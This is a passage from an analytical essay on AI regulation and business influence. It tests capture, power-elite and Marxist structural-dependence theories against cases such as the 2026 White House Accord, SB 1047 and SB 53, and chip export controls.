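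The similarity may be closer in arguments for waiting. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, cite work by Stephen Casper and two co-authors, who argue that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can delay regulation, as demands for more proof did in the debates over tobacco and climate change. A company can benefit from this argument without denying a risk if it persuades legislators that the science is not ready.

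### Safety tests as an argument against binding rules

Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety technology to influence the law. They borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003, when file-sharing software was undermining copyright. Some technologies help a company avoid existing rules. For example, a company may encrypt customer data before sharing it and then argue that privacy law no longer applies. Others help it influence future rules, and Yew and Judge put AI safety evaluations in this group.

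Evaluations test whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have voluntary frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards if their models reach a given level of ability. These promises depend on the tests correctly detecting when a model has reached that level. Anthropic's framework describes its evaluations as providing "strong evidence" of a model's skill, and OpenAI's calls its own "science-backed".

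When governments consider binding rules, the same companies stress that the tests are immature. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's 2024 response to the California safety bill SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too new to support a law. Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more credible.

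The two claims can both be true, because a test may be the best evidence a company has for its own decisions and still be too crude to write into a statute that takes years to amend. Immature tests are a reason for flexible law, but not for having no law. A company that objects only to fixed tests should be able to accept a duty like New York's, which doesn't prescribe any, so it would need another argument to oppose every duty.

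An evaluation can both protect the public and help a company resist regulation. Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are useless or that companies are insincere about safety. Their case shows how an argument for voluntary measures works, but not that the argument changed any legislator's vote.

### Firms that ask for binding rules

Anyone who holds that AI companies want weak rules has to explain why some ask for strong ones. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency. In mid-2026 Amodei called for binding regulation like that for cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Michael Hiltzik's October 2026 L.A. Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI*. Hiltzik answers that the industry welcomes regulation "as long as it's regulation it has designed".

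Hiltzik bases his argument mainly on which regulator the companies prefer. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the main US regulator of AI should be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hiltzik doubts the center's independence because nearly every AI company belongs to a NIST consortium on AI standards. He compares the proposal to one from the cryptocurrency industry in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of a large exchange, asked Congress to put digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Hiltzik argues that the industry chose the commission because its budget was small and because the industry feared the better-funded Securities and Exchange Commission. He notes that the White House Accord never mentions government oversight.

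The accord is good evidence that its signatories will accept voluntary oversight, but it doesn't show that they would oppose a law. The case against the Center is more speculative. Universities belong to the same consortium, and a company might prefer the Center because its staff know how to test models. The view would also be impossible to disprove if opposing a law counted as evidence that a company wants weak rules, and supporting one counted as evidence that the company designed it.

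Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave other reasons why a company might support regulation. One believed that some companies sincerely want to protect public health and safety. Another thought that sincere support could end up serving more self-interested companies. A congressional veteran suggested that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up.

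Whether a firm keeps supporting a bill after it becomes stricter could help to separate these motives. Suppose two developers endorse a bill requiring outside audits, and a committee then lets the auditors inspect unreleased models and gives the regulator enough money to check the auditors' work. One developer withdraws its support and proposes restoring the original text. The other keeps supporting the bill, although it will have to change its practices and gains no advantage over rivals. The second developer's support is much harder to explain as a wish for weak rules. The first may still have an honest objection, for instance that more inspectors make it easier to steal a model, but it should then be willing to accept secure inspection.

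Private records would reveal more than public endorsements. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One interviewee said trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and others said large companies have more control over those associations' positions. If a company endorses a bill that its trade association is trying to defeat, emails and meeting notes could show whether the company tried to change the association's position or helped write it.

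## The power-elite view: a small connected group decides

The sociologist C. Wright Mills started from the people who run large organisations, rather than from what a company wants, as theories of entry-barrier capture and corrosive capture do. He asked where these people came from, whom they knew and which decisions they took. Someone who applies his view to AI would ask whether the same few dozen people settle the rules among themselves, regardless of whether the rules turn out strict or weak.

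### Mills and Domhoff on how an elite rules

In *The Power Elite* (1956), Mills argued that three groups made the decisions that mattered most in the United States: the heads of the largest corporations, the top military commanders and the leaders of the executive branch. These institutions had grown larger and more centralised, so decisions at the top affected more people than before. His examples included the atomic bombing of Japan and the war in Korea. Ordinary citizens had almost no say, while Congress and most lobby groups bargained over lesser matters at what he called the middle levels of power, where they often blocked one another.

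Mills gave several reasons why these leaders tended to act together. Many came from well-off families and had attended the same schools and universities. They also moved between top posts in different fields. Under President Eisenhower, the Wall Street lawyer John Foster Dulles became secretary of state and the president of General Motors, Charles Wilson, became secretary of defense. They sometimes coordinated openly, but Mills did not think they formed a conspiracy. He thought their power came from their positions, so a chief executive who lost the job would lose most of that power.

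G. William Domhoff explained in *Who Rules America?* (first published in 1967) and later books how the preferences of a small connected group become policy. Companies and wealthy families give money to foundations and think tanks, which pay experts to study a problem. Executives and experts then discuss the results in groups such as the Council on Foreign Relations and agree on proposals. Finally, members of these groups take the proposals into government as witnesses, advisers or appointees. This can work without bribery, because officials may never see another proposal worked out in as much detail.

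Researchers measure such ties with a table that has a row for each person, a column for each organisation, and a 1 marking each membership. If A is this table, AAᵀ gives the number of organisations that each pair of people share, and AᵀA gives the number of people that each pair of organisations share. Suppose Ames sits on the boards of a foundation and a think tank, Park belongs to the think tank and a government panel, and Cole belongs to all three. Two people then link the foundation to the think tank, but only Cole links the foundation directly to the panel. Researchers can tell from these counts who could have passed on money or advice, but not whether anyone did or whether it made a difference.

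### Power over decisions and over the agenda

In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), the political scientist Robert Dahl objected that Mills had not examined a series of actual decisions. To show that an elite rules, Dahl argued, a researcher must define the group clearly, find a fair sample of important decisions on which it disagreed with other groups, and show that it regularly got its way. A group with enormous resources may be too divided to use them. Dahl also objected to theories that nobody could disprove because a believer could propose hidden leaders whenever the visible ones turned out not to rule.

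Dahl applied his method to the city of New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961). He traced decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and found that mostly different people influenced each. Domhoff re-examined the case in *Who Really Rules?* (1978) and concluded that business leaders and Yale University had done more to bring about the redevelopment than Dahl believed.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl had missed half the subject, because people also exercise power when they keep an issue from coming up for decision. They imagined a discontented professor who plans to attack a policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. A researcher who studied only the votes at that meeting would find no conflict. But an issue can also be missing from the agenda because few people care about it.

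Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) tells these cases apart by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary's economy. The company said little about the issue, but local leaders anticipated what it might do. East Chicago gives some evidence of what Gary might have done without a dominant employer.

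### Whose preferences become policy

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page attempted a much larger test in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

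They then estimated the influence of each group while holding the views of the others constant. With every measure rescaled from 0 to 1, the estimated effect on adoption was 0.76 for affluent citizens, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, which they could not distinguish from zero. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when a fifth of affluent citizens favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four-fifths did. The three measures together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

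Critics pointed out that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same things, which makes it hard to estimate their influence separately. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which average citizens had real influence and found that the method could badly underestimate it. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time, or about 98 wins to 87, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

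Gilens and Page replied that counting majorities treats a trivial difference of opinion like a large one, while their estimates take the size of the difference into account. They added that citizens who get what they want only when richer people happen to agree have little power of their own. Gilens separately disputed the assumptions behind Bashir's simulations. The reply about majorities is sound, but the estimate for average citizens then depends on a fairly small number of questions on which the groups differed a lot.

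Even if the original result is right, it is weak evidence for Mills, because a person at the 90th percentile of income earned about $146,000 in 2012 and had no more personal access to the president than most people. To learn whether a small circle decides AI policy, one has to look at particular decisions, as Dahl recommended.

### Who made the White House Accord

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to a state dinner for the Chinese president in September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, and sent a draft to other executives before they met President Trump on 29 September.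 Huang gathered support for the draft, and two people told Politico that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives of the six companies that signed: Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. Every guest named in Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella all* came from a technology company. Under the one-page accord, each signatory should set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the arrangement. The accord contains no penalties and, as signed, no deadlines.

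Much of this fits Mills's account of a power elite. The heads of a few corporations and the executive branch produced the accord within about a week, and Congress had no formal part in it. But the accord isn't binding, so the important decision was the president's choice to rely on it instead of a regulator. The White House had been considering a more demanding plan that summer.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that an industry-backed body should examine advanced models before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and is itself supervised by a government agency. Some senior officials liked the idea and presented it to Trump and leading AI companies in mid-August. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, which relays a Politico report, says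 that Trump then called Zuckerberg, who opposed the plan. Another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change course, but wanted any appointees to share the president's light-touch approach. About six weeks later, Trump embraced the voluntary accord that Zuckerberg had drafted.

Trump heard Zuckerberg's objections in private before making a decision that Meta could welcome, but he may not have needed persuading. He already favoured light regulation, and other people he listened to opposed the plan. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had suggested a looser, voluntary association like the one that represents Hollywood studios, and Musk supported him, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic account of the Politico report.

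The range of options is better evidence for Bachrach and Baratz. Industry would have run both bodies under consideration, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. Before Trump chose, officials had apparently narrowed the question to which kind of self-regulation to have. But nobody has shown that the companies caused this, and a president who dislikes regulation could have narrowed the options alone.

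Five days after the lunch, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He was earlier a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that Dulles once led. Another member, Scott Kupor, runs the federal personnel office and is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The other two members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

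Trump said he had formed the group following the accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave it power to enforce the document. On 3 December its members met the six signatories and agreed with them that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The firms under supervision therefore helped to set their own deadlines. Trump has also told the group to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, so it may hear from a wider range of people than attended the lunch.

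Business leaders had privileged access before Trump returned to office. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* describes a closed Senate meeting on AI regulation in September 2023 at which 13 of 22 reported guests were technology chiefs. The essay argues that governments treat these people as impartial experts although they sell AI. A guest list is weak evidence of power because it doesn't show whether legislators acted on what they heard.

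### Donors and investors on both sides

Some funders of AI safety research and advocacy also own stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. Anthropic's announcement named Tallinn as the lead investor, though the Townhall column about Amodei's proposals says it was Moskovitz. Tallinn funds safety organisations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has given large sums to AI safety groups and to the Horizon fellowships that place technology experts in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, which would remove much of his personal financial interest.

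The RAND Corporation, a think tank, is the clearest example on this side of Domhoff's process, with money, expertise and personal ties all leading towards one decision. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. In December of that year, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting duties for developers of large models. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House and, until that month, was also a trustee of the body that helps to choose Anthropic's board. The reports do not establish what the order would have contained without RAND, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

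People who want faster development and fewer rules have comparable ties. Sacks, the co-founder of Craft Ventures, kept many of his investments while he was the White House adviser on AI. In November 2025, The New York Times counted at least 449 of his holdings with links to AI. Sacks had government ethics waivers and rejected the suggestion that he was benefiting from his post. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, like Kupor. All three men moved from investing in technology companies to posts in the executive branch, the exchange of positions that Mills described.

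Nvidia's connections reached the president. *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, says that Trump's personal accounts bought millions of dollars of Nvidia shares after he returned to office. At least a third of the companies backed by 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, have received money from Nvidia. The White House says independent managers run the president's portfolio, and 1789 Capital says Trump Jr. has no vote on its investments.

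Mills's military leaders also have present-day counterparts. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Meta's chief technology officer and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, who later attended the White House lunch. Dina Powell McCormick, who promotes Meta's interests in Washington, has worked in the State Department, at Goldman Sachs and as Trump's deputy national security adviser, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*.

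In both networks, shared beliefs can explain ties as well as self-interest can. A donor who fears a catastrophe will fund others who fear it, and may invest in the company that seems most careful. An investor who thinks regulation does more harm than good will back start-ups, and may take a government job to argue against new rules. Dave Karpf calls AI safety "a very small world" in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). In a small field, many people will know one another whatever their motives.

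### Whether the theory survives a divided elite

The members of this supposed elite disagree about the main question. Hassabis wanted a body to examine models before release, while Zuckerberg opposed it. Even the accord's supporters read it differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. By Dahl's standard, people with conflicting aims cannot form a ruling elite on the issue that divides them, because some of them lose whatever the government does.

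A defender of Mills could answer that he never expected complete agreement, and that corporate leaders may disagree about the form of regulation but still agree that they should have the largest part in designing it. The FINRA episode fits this weaker claim, since Hassabis and Sacks disagreed about how strict an industry body should be, but neither proposed that government officials do the testing alone. The claim does not hold for the whole elite, because OpenAI had proposed in June that a federal centre be the main regulator, and Amodei had called for binding rules like those for aircraft.

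The agenda was also wider outside the White House. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws. In November 2026, voters elected a Congress that the Journal's report on Powell McCormick describes as wary of AI. People inside Meta began to ask whether she had courted Republicans too much. A small circle may have greatly influenced one president without controlling American AI policy.

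A tie counts as power only if it changes what a government does or considers. As with Carpenter's standard for capture, the hardest part is showing causation, in this case that policy would have moved differently without the contact. Early drafts and officials' notes could provide that evidence, as could a comparison like Crenson's, such as one between two similar proposals of which only one had a well-connected opponent.

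Huang's part in the campaign against state AI laws comes closest to fitting the power-elite view. In late 2025 he told Trump's chief of staff and Sacks in the Oval Office that the president had to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Journal's account of his alliance with Trump. Shortly afterwards, Trump signed an executive order attacking states that enacted such rules, and the Journal credits Huang with helping to prompt it. But many other executives had made the same complaint, so Trump might have signed a similar order without him. The order also did not stop New York's governor from signing the final RAISE Act in March 2026.

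The available evidence does not show whether Trump was ready to approve Hassabis's plan before his call with Zuckerberg. The Super Intelligence Force may provide a clearer test. It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If its drafts show that officials replaced their own proposal with one the signatories supplied in private, that would be evidence of power. The meetings would show only access if officials had already settled on the same proposal before they met the companies.

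## The Marxist view: governments depend on capital

Many Marxists think a government would protect AI companies even if their executives never met an official. Governments need private investment to maintain employment and tax revenue, so they hesitate to do anything that might frighten investors. This dependence gives investors structural power, whereas lobbying, donations and appointments are forms of instrumental power. Marxists have argued since 1969 about which does more to make governments serve capital, meaning the people and companies that own productive wealth. If structural power does more, stricter rules on lobbying or officials' investments would change little.

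### Miliband and Poulantzas on who staffs the state

In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), the political scientist Ralph Miliband attacked the pluralist view of Dahl and others. Pluralists accepted that elites existed, but thought they competed too much to form a ruling class, so that no single interest had too much influence over the state. Miliband presented evidence that ministers, senior civil servants, judges and generals in Western countries came largely from the same comfortable backgrounds as business leaders, and that business had more money and better access than any rival lobby. He also wrote that governments feared losing the confidence of business, a point that summaries of his work often leave out.

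Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek political theorist, reviewed the book in *New Left Review* later that year. He thought Miliband had accepted the pluralists' terms by asking who held which job. Poulantzas called the link between the capitalist class and the state "an objective relation" (quoted in Social Theory Applied, 2017). He meant that a state in a capitalist economy serves capital because of how the system works, and would do so even if every minister came from a trade union. Businesspeople may hold office as a result of this relation.

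Miliband welcomed the review but objected that it gave politics too small a role. If the system determines everything the state does, he argued, it makes no difference whether democrats or fascists are in power. He pressed the criticism in a 1973 review of Poulantzas's book. Poulantzas did not reply to either review until 1976.

American AI policy gives Miliband some support. The country needed private investment under both Biden and Trump, yet Biden imposed reporting duties on AI developers and Trump removed them, so it mattered who was in charge. Poulantzas could answer that neither president threatened the companies' ownership of AI, and that his theory was about conflicts as serious as that. But then his theory would explain little about reporting duties, audits or licences.

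### Investment as a veto

Poulantzas did not explain clearly what would stop a government that wanted to act against capital. Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, a 2020 reprint of a 1977 essay by the American sociologist Fred Block, offers a mechanism. Block doubted that capitalists knew what capitalism needed to survive, and thought most looked after their own profits. He argued that officials have to worry about the whole economy, because a slump reduces what the state can tax or borrow and turns voters against the government. Since private investors largely decide how much economic activity there is, they have a veto over policy.

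They don't have to agree to use it. Each company judges whether the country is stable, whether taxes will rise and whether officials will interfere, and the sum of these judgments is what Block called business confidence. He described what happens when a left-wing government wins an election and attempts major reforms:

- Currency traders expect inflation and sell the country's money.
- If the government continues, prices rise and capital leaves the country.
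- The government then controls prices, imports and currency exchange, which alarms domestic companies, and they stop investing.
- Unemployment rises, and the government loses office or the army removes it.

Block wrote that conspiracies against such a government are "basically superfluous" and that lobbying is only a secondary source of business influence. One of his models was Chile under Salvador Allende, whom the army overthrew in 1973. Chile doesn't clearly support this claim, because the US government secretly worked to undermine Allende, and nobody can say whether a loss of business confidence alone would have brought him down.

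If investors have a veto, the growth of government powers over the past century is hard to explain. Block thought most of the pressure for new powers came from workers, and from officials who wanted more power for themselves. Historians such as Gabriel Kolko gave far-sighted companies a larger role, arguing that railway and meat companies had wanted the federal regulation they got. Officials who face popular pressure try to make concessions that calm the public, enlarge their own powers and upset investors as little as possible.

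The veto also fails in major wars and depressions. In a major war the government directs much of the economy, and in a depression investment has already collapsed, so investors have little left to withhold. Franklin Roosevelt could therefore choose a Treasury secretary from outside finance and take the dollar off gold. By this reasoning, AI companies would have the most structural power during an investment boom and would lose much of it in a crash.

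Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist who was not a Marxist, made a similar argument in *The Market as Prison* (1982). If a government taxes business more heavily or makes it clean up pollution, companies may invest less and employ fewer people, even if nobody intends this as a punishment. Officials expect this loss of investment and jobs, so they rule out many reforms before anyone proposes them, much as Gary's leaders anticipated what U.S. Steel might do. The argument requires only a market system in which governments must persuade companies to invest because they cannot order them to, and it does not depend on a ruling class. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom had suggested that a government could offset strict regulation with financial benefits. An AI developer might accept demanding audits, for example, in a state that also offered it cheap electricity.

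### Przeworski and Wallerstein's model

Two scholars on the left, Michael Wallerstein and Adam Przeworski, made the strongest challenge to this theory. Wallerstein took Przeworski's course on the Marxist theory of the state in 1974, as a graduate student at the University of Chicago. According to Frieden and Przeworski's *General Introduction*, both men decided that the theory rested on a poor understanding of the capitalist economy, and Wallerstein went to learn economics in the department where Stigler taught.

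Their early work supported the idea that governments depend on capital. In one model, a single large union chooses labour's share of income, knowing that companies will invest less if that share is higher. Lower investment leaves workers less to consume later, so a union that looks ahead demands less than it could take now. They extended the argument to taxes and found that a government elected by workers would also have reason to leave owners a substantial share of their income.

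In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested the claim that every government must respect the essential interests of owners of capital. In their model, a government chooses taxes and transfers, and owners choose how much of their profits to invest and how much to consume. They concluded that the claim is false once a policy is in place, because with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment.

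Whether a tax discourages investment depends on what the government taxes. Suppose owners will invest only if they earn at least 5 per cent a year, and a project offers 7 per cent. A 30 per cent tax on all profits cuts the return to 4.9 per cent, so the owners turn the project down. Now suppose the 30 per cent tax applies only to profits that owners take out as income. Owners with $100 of profit can take it out today and keep $70. If they reinvest it, they can take out $107 next year and keep $74.90. That is still 7 per cent more than $70, because the tax takes the same share of both amounts, so they invest. The government can give the money it raises to workers.

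In general, owners invest for a year if

(1 + r)(1 − t₂) ≥ (1 + ρ)(1 − t₁)

where r is the project's return, ρ is the lowest return they will accept, and t₁ and t₂ are the tax rates on profits taken out this year and next year. When the two rates are equal, they cancel, and only r and ρ matter.

If the tax is coming but has not started, t₁ is zero and t₂ is 30 per cent. Owners can keep $100 today or $74.90 next year, so they take the money out now. A one-year project would have to return 50 per cent to change their minds. For money tied up for ten years, the lowest acceptable return rises from 5 per cent to about 8.8 per cent a year. Investment therefore drops before the tax starts, even though the tax would not discourage investment once in force. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that the state may depend on capital in this dynamic sense.

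Governments have a choice, but they must get through the period between announcing a policy and applying it. That period is long in democracies because parties campaign on their plans and legislatures debate them. A government could surprise investors with an immediate tax, but investors might then expect more surprises. Owners may also be able to move their money abroad. Coram (1994) notes in *Structural Dependence* that many scholars expect capital mobility to narrow governments' choices further.

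Swank, in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, looked for this effect in 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984. Low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate taxes, and the cuts were larger during economic crises. This supports the general idea that governments depend on capital, but it fits poorly with Block's claim that a depression frees governments from business opinion. Block may have been right about the 1930s, when the collapse was much deeper than any in Swank's period.

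### AI investment and threats to leave

AI companies account for an unusually large part of recent American growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4 per cent of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but was responsible for 92 per cent of its growth. He cautioned that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower without the AI boom, which would have helped other industries grow and perhaps made up half the difference. The category also includes equipment unrelated to AI. But a president who wants a strong economy at the next election has a reason to avoid rules that might halt data centre construction, even if no company executive asks him to.

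Block's theory concerns the confidence of investors as a whole, and AI developers are only some of them. Banks, insurers and publishers might be more willing to invest if AI companies had to report incidents or pay for damage. AI developers have structural power of their own only if a fall in their spending would hurt the government and would not soon be offset by other companies' spending.

Przeworski and Wallerstein's result is a reason to doubt that a new tax on AI profits would necessarily end the boom. Since July 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they buy it, which brings the profits tax closer to the neutral tax in the example. Congress could in principle raise the tax rate on these companies with little effect on their equipment purchases. But the deduction is worth less to a developer that is losing money, because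 it has no profits to deduct the cost from.

A safety rule is different because it can delay or prevent a release. Companies that expect a licensing law may postpone a data centre until they know its terms, or hurry to release models before it applies. Either way, what they do while legislators debate the bill is a poor guide to how much they will invest once the rule is settled. An executive can therefore honestly report that a proposed law is holding back investment and still be wrong about its lasting effect on investment.

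Companies sometimes openly threaten to leave. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but said days later that it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, noting in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His concern for the industry fits Lindblom's account, but heavy lobbying could also explain the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law.

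A company's threat to leave a state over a new law is more believable if moving would free it from the law. Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year from customers in a state and a new law would cost it $20 million. If the law covers every model sold there, the developer can avoid it only by giving up those customers, which would cost 15 times as much as complying. Moving its offices would take jobs from the state, but the law would still apply. Legislators therefore have less reason to fear such threats when a law covers models sold in the state than when it covers research done there.

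A state can also use a company's wish to stay. After OpenAI made safety commitments and promised to remain in California, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed in October 2025 not to oppose its restructuring plan. Bonta plainly valued the company's presence, but he also obtained concessions.

### Rivalry with China and governments as customers

Fear of falling behind China gives a government a reason to go easy on AI companies, separate from tax revenue or jobs. Abiri blames this fear for much of the retreat from regulation and treats it mainly as a mistake about how nations become secure. A Marxist could reply that companies benefit from the fear whether or not they encourage it. But in Block's theory, a serious conflict between states can weaken business by giving officials a justification for controlling production.

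The United States has restricted one of its most valuable companies on national security grounds. Since October 2022 it has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China despite Nvidia's objections. In April 2025 it extended the limits to a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier ones, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. Trump agreed to let sales resume that summer after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied him. The restrictions are hard to explain if the government could not act against a major investor. Either Huang's access to Trump or Nvidia's economic importance could explain the reversal.

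Governments also depend on AI companies as suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had six months to replace them, which suggests switching was inconvenient but possible. A government with several suppliers can punish one of them, but it would find it much harder to act against all of them at once, or against a cloud company that stores its data and runs its software.

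*Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, warns that the largest AI companies could become too big to fail as governments come to see their infrastructure as essential to growth and security. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) argues that these companies combine control of the technology with political influence, and so affect which problems officials notice and which solutions they consider. The argument combines structural and instrumental power, which are hard to separate when an official relies on a company for both software and advice about it.

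### If AI replaces workers

In Block's account, workers push governments into reforms that investors dislike. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff suggest why this pressure might weaken. They argue that capital develops AI partly to reduce its need for human labour. They also argue that AI could become a general condition of production, as roads and electricity are, while a few companies own it. They reject the hope that automation will end capitalism by itself, and think people would have to take control of the technology through political struggle.

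Two works from 2025 reach a related conclusion without Marxist theory. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and cooperation. If AI did most of the work, governments would have less reason to listen to voters, even without a coup or any deliberate plan. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and can neglect its people. Norway, however, had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has shared the proceeds widely, which suggests that institutions would also matter a great deal in an AI economy. All three works describe a future economy, so they cannot explain the AI laws of 2025 and 2026.

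### Strict rules, lax rules and national differences

Critics can fairly complain that the theory fits almost any outcome. Its proponents can say that a legislature rejected an AI law to protect investment, or that it passed the law as a concession to keep capitalism stable. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, himself a Marxist, acknowledged the gap in the outline of his 1995 *Seminar on the Theory of the State*, writing that class relations constrain the state but that this leaves open how much progressive change is possible within the constraints.

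The theory becomes testable if its supporters say in advance which rules investors would punish and when. Block partly did this by saying that major reforms would fail except during wars, depressions and periods of reconstruction. SB 53 is a weak test of the claim because publishing a safety framework costs a large developer little. If a legislature passed a licensing law during a boom and enforced it by delaying an important model, and investment did not fall for long, that would be strong evidence against Block's theory.

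Structural power also fits awkwardly with Carpenter's definition of capture, because it can weaken an AI law without any intent or effort by the industry. Officials who hold back because they fear job losses may even be serving the public. URPE, an association of radical economists, argues that companies can shape politics by following market signals when they invest, even if they intend no political effect. If that is right, a search for emails and secret meetings would miss much of business's influence, but the influence it missed would not count as capture under Carpenter's definition.

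The Marxist view also has difficulty explaining national differences. Every capitalist country needs investment, yet the European Union passed a binding AI Act while the US Congress had no equivalent law by December 2026. Skocpol (1980) made a similar objection in a study of the New Deal, arguing that Marxists of all kinds had given too little weight to the independent effects of how states and parties are organised. Swank's later book, *Global Capital, Political Institutions, and Policy Change in Developed Welfare States* (2002), also found that the effect of mobile capital on welfare policy depended on a country's institutions.

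A supporter of the theory could say that Europe regulated more strictly because it had fewer leading AI companies to lose. There is some evidence for this within Europe. In November 2023 France and Germany, home to the developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, joined Italy in opposing binding rules for the models that other AI products are built on. But Mistral also lobbied against the rules, and California, which has more leading AI companies than anywhere else, was the first American state to pass a frontier AI law.

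*Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) argues that a company's structural power over a government depends on how much each would lose if the company left. During the 2008 financial crisis, both governments wanted healthy banks to accept public money alongside weak ones. American officials could compel their largest banks to accept it because those banks depended on the American market and its regulators. HSBC could refuse the British government because it earned most of its income outside Britain. By this reasoning, an AI developer that earns a third of its revenue in Europe has much less power over the European Union than one that earns a twentieth there.

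### Public attention and the 2026 elections

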